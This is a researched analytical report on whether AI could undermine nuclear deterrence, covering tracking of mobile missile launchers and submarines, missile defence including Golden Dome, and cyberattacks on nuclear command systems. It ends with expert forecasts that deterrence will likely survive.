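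Mass production could lower the price further. SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites cost about $250,000 each, compared with $50 million for the Iridium satellites of the 1990s, and Pimpale expects advanced AI to make tracking cheaper still. If radar satellites became ten times cheaper, MacDonald's system might cost a few tens of billions of dollars, which the United States could afford. Russia and China would be unwise to rely on the price staying high.

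The countermeasures are a more lasting obstacle. With enough satellites, the United States could close the gaps in coverage and view each road from several angles, which would defeat some of the methods that Li and MacDonald described. Crews could no longer wait until no satellite was overhead, but they could still use decoys, disguises and jammers. Extra satellites would not by themselves show which of two identical lorries was carrying a missile.

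### If moving stops working

Gottemoeller, the former arms negotiator, calls the larger worry the "standstill conundrum". If sensors and data analysis could track mobile missiles and submarines continuously, moving would protect them no better than standing still. On land, this would affect Russia and China sooner than the United States, which has no mobile intercontinental missiles.

Lieber and Press advise countries to keep several different kinds of nuclear forces, so that a breakthrough against one does not expose the others. They also warn that arms reductions leave an attacker with fewer targets to find. China may have reached a similar conclusion. Bracken suggested in 2020 that a forecast doubling of its arsenal might reflect fear of AI-directed searches, and the desert silos that China began building that year rely on their number instead of concealment for protection.

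Better tracking could be most dangerous at the start of a crisis. Even a system that could not follow launchers through the countryside might detect them preparing to leave their garrisons, and an attacker that expected war might be tempted to strike before they left. Bracken points out that no country has ever sent out its whole mobile missile force, so nobody knows how a rival would react. Crews could avoid a mass departure during a crisis by moving a few launchers at a time in peacetime, as Li recommended for China.

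Li thought China could do this safely because it stored its warheads away from the missiles. But he warned that if the United States claimed, even falsely, that it could track the launchers, and Chinese leaders believed it, they might keep warheads on the missiles while moving them.

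## Engineering studies: can missile submarines be found?

If the United States could track every mobile launcher on land, Russia and China would depend even more on their missile submarines. For about a decade, some analysts have warned that new sensors, underwater drones and AI will make the oceans "transparent", so that submarines can no longer hide. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) checked this claim technology by technology. He found that only applying AI to passive sonar, which listens for the sounds a submarine makes, can improve detection. Even there he expects gradual rather than revolutionary improvement, and he thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

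Sanchez used order-of-magnitude estimates, which aim to be right to within about a factor of ten and so are precise enough to reject a sensor that falls short by a factor of a thousand. In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, an earlier talk on the study, he explained that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not solve the problems that limit detection today. Satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible.

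### Why the sea hides submarines

Navies hunt submarines mainly by sound, because low-frequency sound can cross an ocean. Salt water conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio and radar waves within a short distance. Light travels further, but seldom more than a couple of hundred metres.

But sound rarely travels through the sea in a straight line. It moves faster in warm water and under high pressure, and it bends towards water where it moves more slowly. Near the surface, where the water gets colder with depth, sound bends down. Much deeper, the rising pressure bends it back up. Some sound can travel for hundreds of miles in the layer between, called the deep sound channel, while other parts of the sea get almost none.

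Shallow water is even less predictable. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites measurements near the Chinese island of Hainan where a small change in direction changed sound loss by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, growing ship traffic has recently raised the noise about tenfold per decade. Warming may also make the oceans harder to search. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) modelled the effect of warming on underwater sound and found shorter detection ranges in most of the areas it studied.

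A modern missile submarine makes very little noise against this background. Engineers mount its machinery so that vibrations do not reach the hull, and the captain keeps the speed low.

A Chinese naval study estimated how far away American sonar could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre gap between Japanese islands that leads to the open Pacific. Stefanick reproduces its results.

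| Passive sonar | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

The ranges are so wide because conditions in the strait vary so much. In shallower water they would be considerably shorter.

### Finding one submarine and following them all

Detecting a submarine once is of little use to an attacker. Within two hours, a submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres, since it does not have to stay on roads as a mobile launcher does. As with launchers, the attacker would need to know every submarine's position at the same moment.

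Stefanick estimates how long it would take the United States to find five Russian or Chinese missile submarines hiding in 3 million square kilometres of sea. He assumes that it sends ten attack submarines, the type that hunts other submarines, and that each travels at 10 km/h and detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side. Together they would sweep 2,000 square kilometres an hour and take about 63 days to cover the area once.

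One sweep would find every submarine that stayed still. A moving submarine can enter water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it by time t is roughly 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the length of one sweep. The chance is 63 percent after one sweep and 95 percent after three sweeps, which would take about six months. The chance of having found all five submarines by then would be only 77 percent.

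These assumptions favour the hunters, who have perfect sonar within 10 kilometres, no false alarms and nobody trying to stop them. Keeping ten submarines in each country's waters would also require two-fifths of the 50 attack submarines the United States had in 2022.

The hunters would also have to keep following each submarine they found. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but usually not its distance, so the follower has to manoeuvre and compare directions from different places. Trailing works well if the follower is quieter than its target and can move faster without giving itself away. American submarines had those advantages over Soviet ones for much of the Cold War. Stefanick thinks long covert trailing is unreliable without them, and that the United States is very unlikely to regain its old lead.

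### What AI adds to passive sonar

False alarms are as much of a problem at sea as on the roads. Waves, whales and fishing boats will constantly set off a sonar that reports very faint signals. Tracking software joins separate detections into a submarine's path. With too many false alarms, it joins unrelated detections and can lose the real submarine, however much computing power it has.

AI can learn to recognise patterns that older software or a tired operator would miss, so a sonar using it can report fainter signals without more false alarms. If the sonar could detect a signal one-quarter as strong, its detection range would double, because sound that spreads evenly in all directions weakens with the square of the distance. Stefanick's six-month search would then take three months. The table shows his calculation for other detection ranges.

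| Detection range | Time for one sweep | Time for a 95% chance of finding a given submarine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 313 days | 31 months |
| 5 km | 125 days | 12 months |
| 10 km | 63 days | 6 months |
| 20 km | 31 days | 3 months |
| 40 km | 16 days | 1.5 months |

Halving the search time would be a real improvement, but ordinary changes in the sea could easily cancel it. By the same arithmetic, a hundredfold rise in background noise would cut the detection range to a tenth. The missile submarine can also use AI to hear a hunter sooner.

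The main weakness of Sanchez's conclusion is that he had to judge AI by algorithms in the unclassified literature. Navies keep their best software and recordings secret, and AI is improving quickly. In *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, Peck (2026) reports that the navy tried an AI-powered sonar during a large Pacific exercise that summer. According to Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026), operators can retrain the system quickly, which should help when a submarine sounds different from the recordings used to train it. But an exercise is a much easier test than finding a Chinese missile submarine hiding in its own waters.

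Asia Times argues, more worryingly, that every improvement in AI modelling shrinks the obstacles the ocean creates. This is true as long as the recording contains some usable trace of the submarine, but better software can't recover a sound that has faded far enough into random noise. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) likewise concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent, at least for now.

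### Active sonar

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a silent submarine, but the pulse also reveals the searcher's presence. If sound spreads evenly, the pulse weakens with the square of the distance to the target, while the echo weakens with the fourth power because it must also travel back. At ten times the distance, the pulse is 100 times fainter and the echo 10,000 times fainter. A submarine can therefore hear the sonar from much further away than the sonar can detect it, and can turn away in time. Hull coatings weaken the echo further. Stefanick reports that one type of active sonar typically has a range of only 3.5 to 5 kilometres in the Yellow Sea.

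A country defending its own waters has less need to hide, so active sonar suits it. It can put loud transmitters in some places and silent receivers in others, so that an intruder hears the pulses but cannot tell where the receivers are. AI could help either side distinguish a submarine's echo from that of a rock or a wreck, but the target would still hear the pulse.

### Searching from above

Radar cannot detect a deep submarine directly, but it might detect the submarine's effect on the surface. A moving hull leaves a turbulent wake and disturbs the layers of warmer and colder water around it, which can slightly change the ripples above. The United States and the Soviet Union worked extensively on detecting these changes from space. Missile submarines on patrol are normally both slow and deep. In Chinese simulations that Stefanick cites, either condition sharply reduced the chance of detection,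 as did strong wind.

AI might spot a wake that a human analyst would overlook, but currents, wind and ships make similar patterns all over the sea. Stefanick finds no evidence that a radar satellite could reliably detect a missile submarine on patrol while keeping false alarms low. He thinks China might have more success using radar aircraft against American attack submarines, which would have to move fairly fast in shallow Chinese waters.

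Lidar, which works like radar but with laser light, could detect the submarine itself. CSIS's *Non-acoustic submarine detection* gives lidar's present limit as a depth of about 200 metres, which some people expect to reach 500. Searching from orbit would take a very powerful laser. A satellite moves at about 7,000 metres per second, and Stefanick assumes that it would need three pulses while crossing a submarine 10 metres wide, or about 2,000 pulses a second. Each pulse would need about one joule of energy to produce a detectable return, so the laser would have to run at about 2 kilowatts, compared with around 10 kilowatts for the least powerful laser weapons. Clouds, which cover between 50 and 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, would also interrupt the search. AI could learn to distinguish submarines from whales in the light that returns to the satellite, but it could not make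 up for light that clouds or water had blocked.

A submarine's steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, and instruments usually cannot detect it beyond about a kilometre. Some claim that quantum magnetometers, which use the behaviour of atoms to measure very weak fields, might extend the range to 6 kilometres. The signal there is 216 times (6³) weaker than at one kilometre, so natural magnetic variations and decoys would be more likely to cause false alarms, though AI could filter out some of them. *Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021) points out that sonar still has a longer range. Aircraft searching for the distortion also have to fly low, which would be dangerous near Russian or Chinese air defences.

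Physicists have proposed finding submarines by detecting antineutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and that neither the hull nor the sea can block. But nearly all of them pass straight through a detector too. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) reconsiders the idea now that detectors have improved, though it describes the conclusion of an earlier study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, as "rather negative".

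### Underwater drones

Underwater drones need AI more than the other technologies do, because they cannot rely on constant radio contact with an operator. Stefanick expected that a drone able to hunt far from home without human help would take a long time to develop. AI has advanced so quickly that software may stop being the main obstacle sooner than he thought, but the drone would still need energy and a way to communicate.

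He cites a Chinese calculation that a large drone with an improved power system could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h but only 560 kilometres at 19 km/h. At the higher speed it would run out of energy in about 30 hours, while a missile submarine can stay at sea for months.

Drones could instead follow a submarine in relays. Nobody would know where the submarine was going, so replacements would have to wait all over the ocean. Stefanick assumes that drones could signal to each other over 10 kilometres, and so spaces them that far apart. Covering 10 million square kilometres of American patrol areas would take about 100,000 drones, with many more under repair or on their way. At the same spacing, 3 million square kilometres of Russian or Chinese home waters would take 30,000.

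The number of drones needed falls with the square of their signalling range. If drones could signal quietly over 100 kilometres, 300 would cover the same home waters, although each would have further to travel to take over trailing a submarine. A breakthrough in underwater communication might help the hunters more than better AI would. For now, Stefanick thinks even a 10-kilometre signal would probably be loud enough for the submarine to detect.

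*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion because cheap drones can carry only short-range sensors. A navy would therefore need large numbers of drones to watch even a small area without gaps. Narrow straits would require fewer, but probably still many.

Drones on the surface can use radio and carry more fuel than those underwater. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* discusses surface drones that might trail submarines and cost about $20 million each, far less than an attack submarine. But Russia and China could spot them and, in a war, sink them. American progress on underwater drones has also been slow. The navy's extra-large Orca drone is about five years late, according to *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026).

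### A more pessimistic forecast

In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Sanchez. These nine researchers, most of them at the Australian National University, judged that the oceans were at least "likely" to become transparent by the 2050s, and from some perspectives "very likely". They expected new ways of hiding submarines to lower the probability only from very likely to likely.

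They began by listing broad developments, such as better underwater communication and better autonomous vehicles, and gave each possible outcome an equal chance. They then estimated how each development would affect the others. For example, they judged that if underwater communication became good enough, it was "likely", or about 75 percent probable, that autonomous vehicles could form a dense sensor network. A program called Intelfuze combined these judgements into an overall probability.

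The result is based on what the group believed after a workshop in 2019, not on sensor measurements. Bradbury and his colleagues chose not to base their forecast on particular devices because they argued that nobody can predict science in detail more than a decade or so ahead. That is a fair point about the 2050s, and Sanchez cannot rule out a sensor that nobody has invented. But Bradbury's group does not explain how drones would get the extra endurance and signalling range they need according to Stefanick's figures.

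These studies also set a lower standard than a disarming strike would require. They call an ocean transparent if sensors can detect large objects in it, such as submarines. An attacker would have to track every missile submarine, possibly for months, while the other side used decoys and jammed or cut the attacker's communications.

### When American submarines trailed Soviet ones

Outside experts have been too confident in the past that submarines could stay hidden. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Long and Green quote, called it "inconceivable" that a navy could covertly trail an entire fleet for long. Yet in the late 1960s and early 1970s, American submarines regularly followed Soviet missile submarines, sometimes for a whole patrol.

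Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so most of the submarines carrying them had to sail from their northern ports into the Atlantic, through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The United States listened for them with SOSUS, a network of seabed microphones that used the deep sound channel to detect submarines hundreds of miles away. SOSUS gave only a rough position, but that was enough to send an attack submarine to intercept. If the attack submarine lost the Soviet submarine, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find it again. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet ones they were trailing.

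From the 1970s, longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines threaten the United States from waters near home. Soviet designers also made their boats much quieter. Stefanick notes that the Akula class of attack submarines was about as hard to detect as the American Los Angeles class. But the American advantage faded slowly. David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the late 1980s, recalled of Soviet submarines that the navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were".

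Sanchez and Stefanick could be unaware of a similar secret success. But the earlier success depended on noisy submarines that had to use a route the United States could watch. Russia's missile submarines mostly no longer have these problems, but China's still do to some extent.

### Chinese and Russian submarines today

In 2009 American naval intelligence judged that China's Jin-class missile submarines were easier to detect than Russia's Akula submarines. Newer versions are probably quieter. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the United States to be sure of finding them once a crisis began.

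Geography is a more lasting problem for China. The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* points out that the seas around China are fairly shallow and enclosed, and that the United States and its allies patrol them. Martinson describes work by Chinese naval authors who believe that American ships, aircraft, submarines and seabed sensors can track Chinese submarines. China can keep its missile submarines close to home, but from most of those waters their missiles cannot reach the continental United States.

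An American submarine searching for a Chinese one in China's home waters risks being detected by Chinese sensors, and the risk grows the longer it searches. If, on average, it would need 60 days to find its target and the sensors would need 20 days to find it, China has a 75 percent chance of making the first detection. China can raise that chance by adding sensors, and its missile submarines can deliberately pass over them to expose any submarine that is following.

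China announced in 2017 that it would spend more than $300 million on an undersea surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a broader system that reaches from the seabed to space. Russia is developing an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres. Stefanick expects such technology to protect missile submarines sooner than it threatens them, because sensors and drones are much easier to supply and repair near home. Mines are a further danger to intruders.

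In a conventional war, the United States might unintentionally threaten China's missile submarines. Its forces would be hunting Chinese attack submarines in the same waters, and Beijing could mistake this for the start of a disarming strike. Stefanick cites advice that Washington consider limiting such operations, even if this somewhat weakened its conventional campaign.

Russia's newer Borei-class boats may be nearly as quiet as American submarines, but quietness does not protect them in port. Russia could send more boats out in a crisis, though satellites might see them leave and American attack submarines might be waiting nearby. An attack submarine that follows a boat from port avoids the months of searching in Stefanick's calculation. To disarm the fleet, the United States would have to follow every boat that sailed, since a single Borei carries 16 missiles with several warheads each.

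## Missile defence and attacks on command systems

If one Russian Borei submarine escaped an American first strike, it could still fire its missiles at the United States. American interceptors might shoot down the warheads, or an attack on Russia's command system might stop the crew from receiving the launch order. Either could defeat retaliation without the United States having to find every weapon.

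### Three chances to intercept

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines the problems of intercepting a long-range missile in each of its three phases of flight. In the boost phase, the rocket's engines burn for three to five minutes. Their flame makes the missile easy to see, and one hit can stop all its warheads, but an interceptor has to start nearby and leave within about a minute of the missile's launch.

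In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This allows time for more than one attempt to intercept them, but decoys coast along with them. The terminal phase begins when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere and lasts about a minute. Air resistance strips away light decoys only in about the last ten seconds, so terminal interceptors can protect only a small area, such as a city or a military base.

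Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the only system now defending the continental United States against intercontinental missiles. It works in the midcourse phase of their flight and has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each interceptor releases a "kill vehicle" that steers into the path of a warhead and destroys it by collision.

Decoys are the main problem for GMD. Space has no air to slow a light object, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release many such balloons or hide the warhead inside one, and can also break up the missile's last stage to create more objects. All of these appear to the kill vehicle as points of light until a few seconds before impact. A balloon also costs almost nothing compared with an interceptor, which costs about $70 million.

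### The test record

The US Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system hit its target in 11 of the 20 tests conducted since 1999. The American Physical Society reports that these tests were easier than a real attack would be. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. In every successful test, the target was in bright sunlight against a dark background. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to expect the difference. They have never tested the system against several missiles at once.

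The Pentagon's testing office is more positive, and says GMD can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the system, disputed the first version of the physicists' study, according to Breaking Defense (2022). But the physicists considered only North Korean missiles with one warhead each, and expected Russian and Chinese missiles to be much harder to stop.

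Defences against shorter-range missiles have done better. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, about 60 of its ballistic missiles flew far enough to threaten their targets, and the American Physical Society estimates that Israel and the United States intercepted 60 to 80 percent of them. That was a success against conventional explosives, but the missiles that got through would have caused a catastrophe if they had carried nuclear warheads and reached cities.

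### How many warheads get through

If a defence has a 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead and never runs out of interceptors, on average one warhead in ten will get through, however large the attack.

GMD would run out of interceptors quickly because its operators would fire four or five at each target in case one missed. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of success, as in the tests, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 96 percent. At four per target, the 44 interceptors can engage only 11 warheads. The table compares the two defences, assuming the attacker uses no decoys.

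| Warheads arriving | Average number that get through with 90% interception and unlimited interceptors | Chance that none gets through in that case | Average number that get through GMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 35% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.003% | 89 |
| 1,000 | 100 | Practically zero | 989 |

The figures for GMD favour the defence. A design flaw or a convincing decoy could make all four interceptors miss for the same reason. If each of the ten warheads in the first row travelled with nine identical-looking balloons, there would be 100 possible targets. The interceptors could engage 11 of them, including only about one real warhead, so about nine warheads would get through.

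### Defence after a first strike

GMD could do little against a full Chinese attack, but it might matter much more if the United States struck first. Suppose China has 300 missiles with one warhead each. On the same assumptions, GMD would stop 10 or 11 if China fired them all. If an American first strike had destroyed 95 percent of them, only 15 would be left, and GMD would still stop 10 or 11. The surviving missiles might also launch at different times, which would give the defence longer to deal with each one.

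The United States could also use other interceptors. The American Physical Society reports that the United States planned to have 60 warships equipped for missile defence by late 2023, with room for hundreds of the newest SM-3 interceptors. Together with the GMD interceptors, these would far outnumber China's surviving missiles. In a 2020 test under very favourable conditions, an SM-3 destroyed a target with the range of an intercontinental missile.

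The surviving missiles could still carry decoys. A president who relied on this plan would need both the first strike and the interceptors to work about as well as predicted, and nobody could test them together.

### Interceptors in space

Hitting a missile in its boost phase, before it releases its decoys, avoids most of the decoy problem. Most Russian and Chinese launch sites are too far inland for interceptors fired from ships or aircraft to reach the missiles in time. That leaves interceptors in orbit, each of which is out of range most of the time because it is always moving.

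Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many interceptors the United States would need. Their method can be simplified as follows. They assume that the missiles in China's new silos burn for about 190 seconds. If the defence needs 30 seconds to detect a launch and respond, an interceptor has 160 seconds left. At 4 kilometres per second, it can travel 640 kilometres in that time, so it can defend an area of about 1.3 million square kilometres.

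Orbiting interceptors that pass as far north as the silo field at Hami would be spread over about 344 million square kilometres of the Earth's surface. On average, only about one in 270 would be within range of Hami at any moment. The defence would therefore need about 29,000 interceptors in orbit to have one available for each of Hami's 110 silos. The table shows how this number changes with the missile's burn time and the defence's response time.

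| Missile burn time | Response time | Interceptor's reach | Interceptors in orbit for 110 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 seconds | 30 seconds | 640 km | About 29,000 |
| 190 seconds | 15 seconds | 700 km | About 25,000 |
| 100 seconds | 30 seconds | 280 km | About 154,000 |
| 100 seconds | 15 seconds | 340 km | About 104,000 |

These figures assume only one shot at each missile and an interceptor that reaches full speed instantly. The American Physical Society is more pessimistic, estimating that stopping ten solid-fuel North Korean missiles would take about 16,000 interceptors, even if the system fired almost automatically.

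Faster space-based interceptors would reduce the number needed for a missile defence, but they need larger rockets and are more expensive to launch. Stein and colleagues found that defending against missiles launched from China's silos would take at least several thousand interceptors, even on their most optimistic assumptions. About a fifth would fall out of orbit or fail each year and need replacing.

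China could respond by building missiles that burn faster, or by launching cheap unarmed rockets to use up the interceptors. It could also shoot down the satellites. A 1990 study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cited by Stein and colleagues, estimated that undefended interceptors in orbit would cost about 40 times as much as the small ground-launched weapons needed to destroy them. Today's anti-satellite missiles are probably much more expensive than those in the study.

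### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against all kinds of missile attack, including attacks from Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, would combine interceptors in space with those on land and at sea. According to the Associated Press (2026), Trump said he expected it to be "fully operational before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029.

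The official plan has since become more modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage would link existing defences by 2028. It would protect against an attack by a country such as North Korea, or a surprise attack on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would rely on newer technology, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

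Trump said in May 2025 that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion, and Guetlein now says $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to do what Trump had ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that Guetlein told Congress that outside groups simply multiply the cost of older systems. But the Pentagon refused to brief the budget office on its design, so the office had to base its estimate on a design of its own.

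The budget office's design includes 7,800 interceptors in space, which account for more than 60 percent of the cost. They could engage only ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Army Recognition reports that keeping that many in orbit for 20 years would require about 30,000 satellites. The design also has three land sites with 60 interceptors each. The whole system would still be far too small to stop a full Russian attack.

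Golden Dome has made some progress, but mostly in testing components and software. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors working on space-based interceptors had passed ground tests. The programme's first large-scale tests checked its software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Flight tests of the space-based interceptors begin in 2027. At first, contractors will only have to show that an interceptor can reach a chosen point in space, which is much easier than hitting an accelerating missile.

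Funding is also uncertain. Congress provided $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors in 2025. Trump asked for another $18 billion for Golden Dome projects in a special budget bill for fiscal 2027, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that the bill was unlikely to pass.

### What AI could add to missile defence

AI might help missile defence most by distinguishing warheads from decoys. Software could combine radar and infrared data and look for small differences in how objects wobble or change temperature. If this let GMD ignore most of the balloons in the earlier example, the system would be much more effective. AI could also predict a warhead's path and assign interceptors faster than human operators can.

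It is hard to train AI to tell warheads from decoys without knowing what real Chinese or Russian decoys look like. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals have strong reasons to hide this information, and could mislead an AI system by changing how their missiles behave in tests that the United States observes. An attacker can also give every object a different appearance, so that the software has no fixed pattern to learn. If a balloon hides all signs of the warhead inside it, better software will not reveal them, and the defence would need a different kind of sensor.

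AI could shorten the response time of a boost-phase defence. Cutting it from 30 to 15 seconds would reduce the number of interceptors needed against China's silo-based missiles from about 29,000 to 25,000. That would save money but leave people practically no time to decide whether to fire, and Stein and colleagues warn that such a system might attack a peaceful space launch. China could also more than offset the improvement with faster-burning missiles.

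Cheaper interceptors might matter more. Stein and colleagues use a price of $1.3 million each, which they consider unrealistically low. At that price, 29,000 interceptors would cost about $38 billion, excluding launch costs. A kill vehicle for the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system costs about $60 million in today's money, and 29,000 of those would cost $1.7 trillion. AI could help to design lighter interceptors and automate their production, and some forecasters expect it to make defence cheaper than attack. But it could also make missiles and decoys cheaper.

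No interceptor in space would stop a nuclear weapon that a boat had carried into a harbour, or Russia's Poseidon torpedo.

### Blocking the order to retaliate

A "decapitation" strike is a surprise attack that tries to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Golden Dome's first stage is meant to stop this kind of attack. The United States might try one against Russia or China, using missiles, cyber operations or both.

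To retaliate, a country has to detect the attack, decide on a response and send the order, and its crews have to receive the order and carry it out. An attacker could stop retaliation by blocking any one of these steps, but it would have to disable every backup for that step almost simultaneously, before anyone sent an order by another route.

A command system can have many backups. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American one has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) says that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems.

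Russia and China publish much less about their command systems. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites research for an American air force institute in describing Chinese command posts in underground bunkers, on road vehicles and in aircraft. In a nuclear war, orders would probably go directly from the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, to the launch units. This would save time and leave fewer intermediate headquarters for an attacker to disrupt.

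AI might help an attacker find command vehicles on roads, much as it might help find missile launchers. It could also help track command aircraft, although the curve of the Earth limits how far away radar can detect them. But some bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and an attacker who knows exactly where one is may still be unable to destroy it with a nuclear weapon.

Redundant links add further protection. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of disabling each of five independent links, it has a 59 percent chance of disabling all five. With ten links, the chance falls to 35 percent. The calculation assumes that the links fail independently, but several might use the same software or parts from the same supplier, so that one flaw affects them all.

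The threat to nuclear command systems may be growing. Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice* that the United States is replacing old analogue command equipment with digital systems, which are faster and work together more easily but are more exposed to cyberattack. Russia and China would face the same danger if they modernised in the same way.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

An attacker might secretly gain access to some of these systems years in advance, but could not safely test that access by switching them off. If Russia noticed, it might think that an American first strike had begun, and its 2024 policy would allow a nuclear response. Russia might also find and repair the flaw, and the attacker might not know its access was gone until it tried to use it.

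The attacker could practise on a replica, but as Winter-Levy points out, a replica is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the real system, which is secret. Even after a hundred successful attacks on the replica, the attacker could fail against the real system because of a backup radio it had never heard of. Shanahan writes that no current simulation can capture even the whole American command system in a real crisis. An outsider modelling Russia's system would have much less information.

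Even a successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation. If Russian commanders lost contact with their submarines for an hour and then restored it, the submarines could still fire. The delay would help the United States only if it could destroy the submarines within that hour. An attack on the command system would therefore work best when combined with the searches for launchers and submarines, which already seem very difficult.

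### Plans for when the leaders are gone

Some countries have arranged for retaliation to go ahead even if their leaders are dead. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimetr, often known in the West as "Dead Hand", which Winter-Levy describes as a system for automatic retaliation if the national command were destroyed.

The journalist David Hoffman gives a different account in *The Dead Hand* (2009). He writes that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but chose one that left the final decision to a few officers in a deep bunker. The officers could act only if the leadership had given permission in advance, communications with it had failed, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. They would then launch special rockets to broadcast the firing order to the surviving forces. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimetr was still in service, but Russia has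 not published enough to show how automatic it is today.

Killing the president would not be enough to prevent retaliation, whether a computer or a duty officer makes the final decision. Which of them decides matters more for the risk of accidental war, because an officer might recognise a false alarm that an automatic system would miss.

Britain relies on instructions that each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of its missile submarines, who keep the letters sealed on board. A commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens the letter, which may contain an order to retaliate. No outsider knows what the letter says, and a cyberattack cannot change it.

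Such plans also make it dangerous to attack communications. An attack meant to prevent retaliation could help cause it, because a submarine commander who hears nothing from home might eventually conclude that the country has been destroyed.

### What AI can already do to computer networks

Of the capabilities needed for a disarming strike, AI has probably improved most at cyberattack. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. Only that April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small and weakly defended test network.

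The December test was still easier than a real attack. The institute reported that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

A military command network may have no connection to the internet. An attacker would have to get in another way, perhaps through a supplier or a person with access, and then control the attack without a reliable outside connection. The equipment might be decades old or custom-built, with few public documents for an AI model to learn from, and some backups do not use computers at all. Isolation can still fail because people have to bring in new parts and software, and Hays includes supply chains among the things the American military must protect.

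An attacker in a simulation can also fail and try again, but an attack on Russia's command systems would have to work the first time, at the same moment as the missile strikes, while operators were trying to restore their links. The company-network tests do not measure how likely that is.

Russia and China can also use AI to search their own systems for flaws. They can change the equipment and inspect the code, whereas an attacker has to work in secret with incomplete information. But repairing a military system can take years, and an AI model might find a new flaw in hours. The danger would be greatest if one country gained a much better model and could use it before its rivals had time to repair their systems.

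## Forecasts about much more capable AI

Nobody can measure what an AI system of the 2030s will invent, so people who write about it reason from current trends and earlier arms races. Their conclusions deserve less confidence than an interceptor's test record or a calculation of how many satellites it takes to watch a road, which rests on the physical limits of radar. But they consider the possibility, which most engineering studies leave out, that a country might overcome several of the obstacles to a disarming strike at about the same time if AI did most of its military research.

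### The case that deterrence will last

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) predict that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. They accept that AI could make nuclear weapons easier to find, but doubt that this would make a disarming strike possible. Their article, *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, first appeared in Foreign Affairs, and they defended the forecast at greater length in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

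An attacker would have to destroy silos, bombers, mobile launchers and submarines at the same time. If it had a 95 percent chance of complete success against each of the four, and the outcomes were independent, its overall chance would be 81 percent. The attacker with little to gain in the earlier example would accept at most a 2 percent chance of retaliation, so it would need about a 99.5 percent chance against each. A breakthrough in finding mobile launchers would therefore not be enough by itself.

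The rival would also respond, and it would not need equally good AI. The engineering studies support this argument fairly well, since many of the countermeasures they describe are cheap and simple. But these countermeasures work only if a government adopts them in time, and Winter-Levy mentions that the Soviet Union was somewhat slow to protect its submarines in the Cold War.

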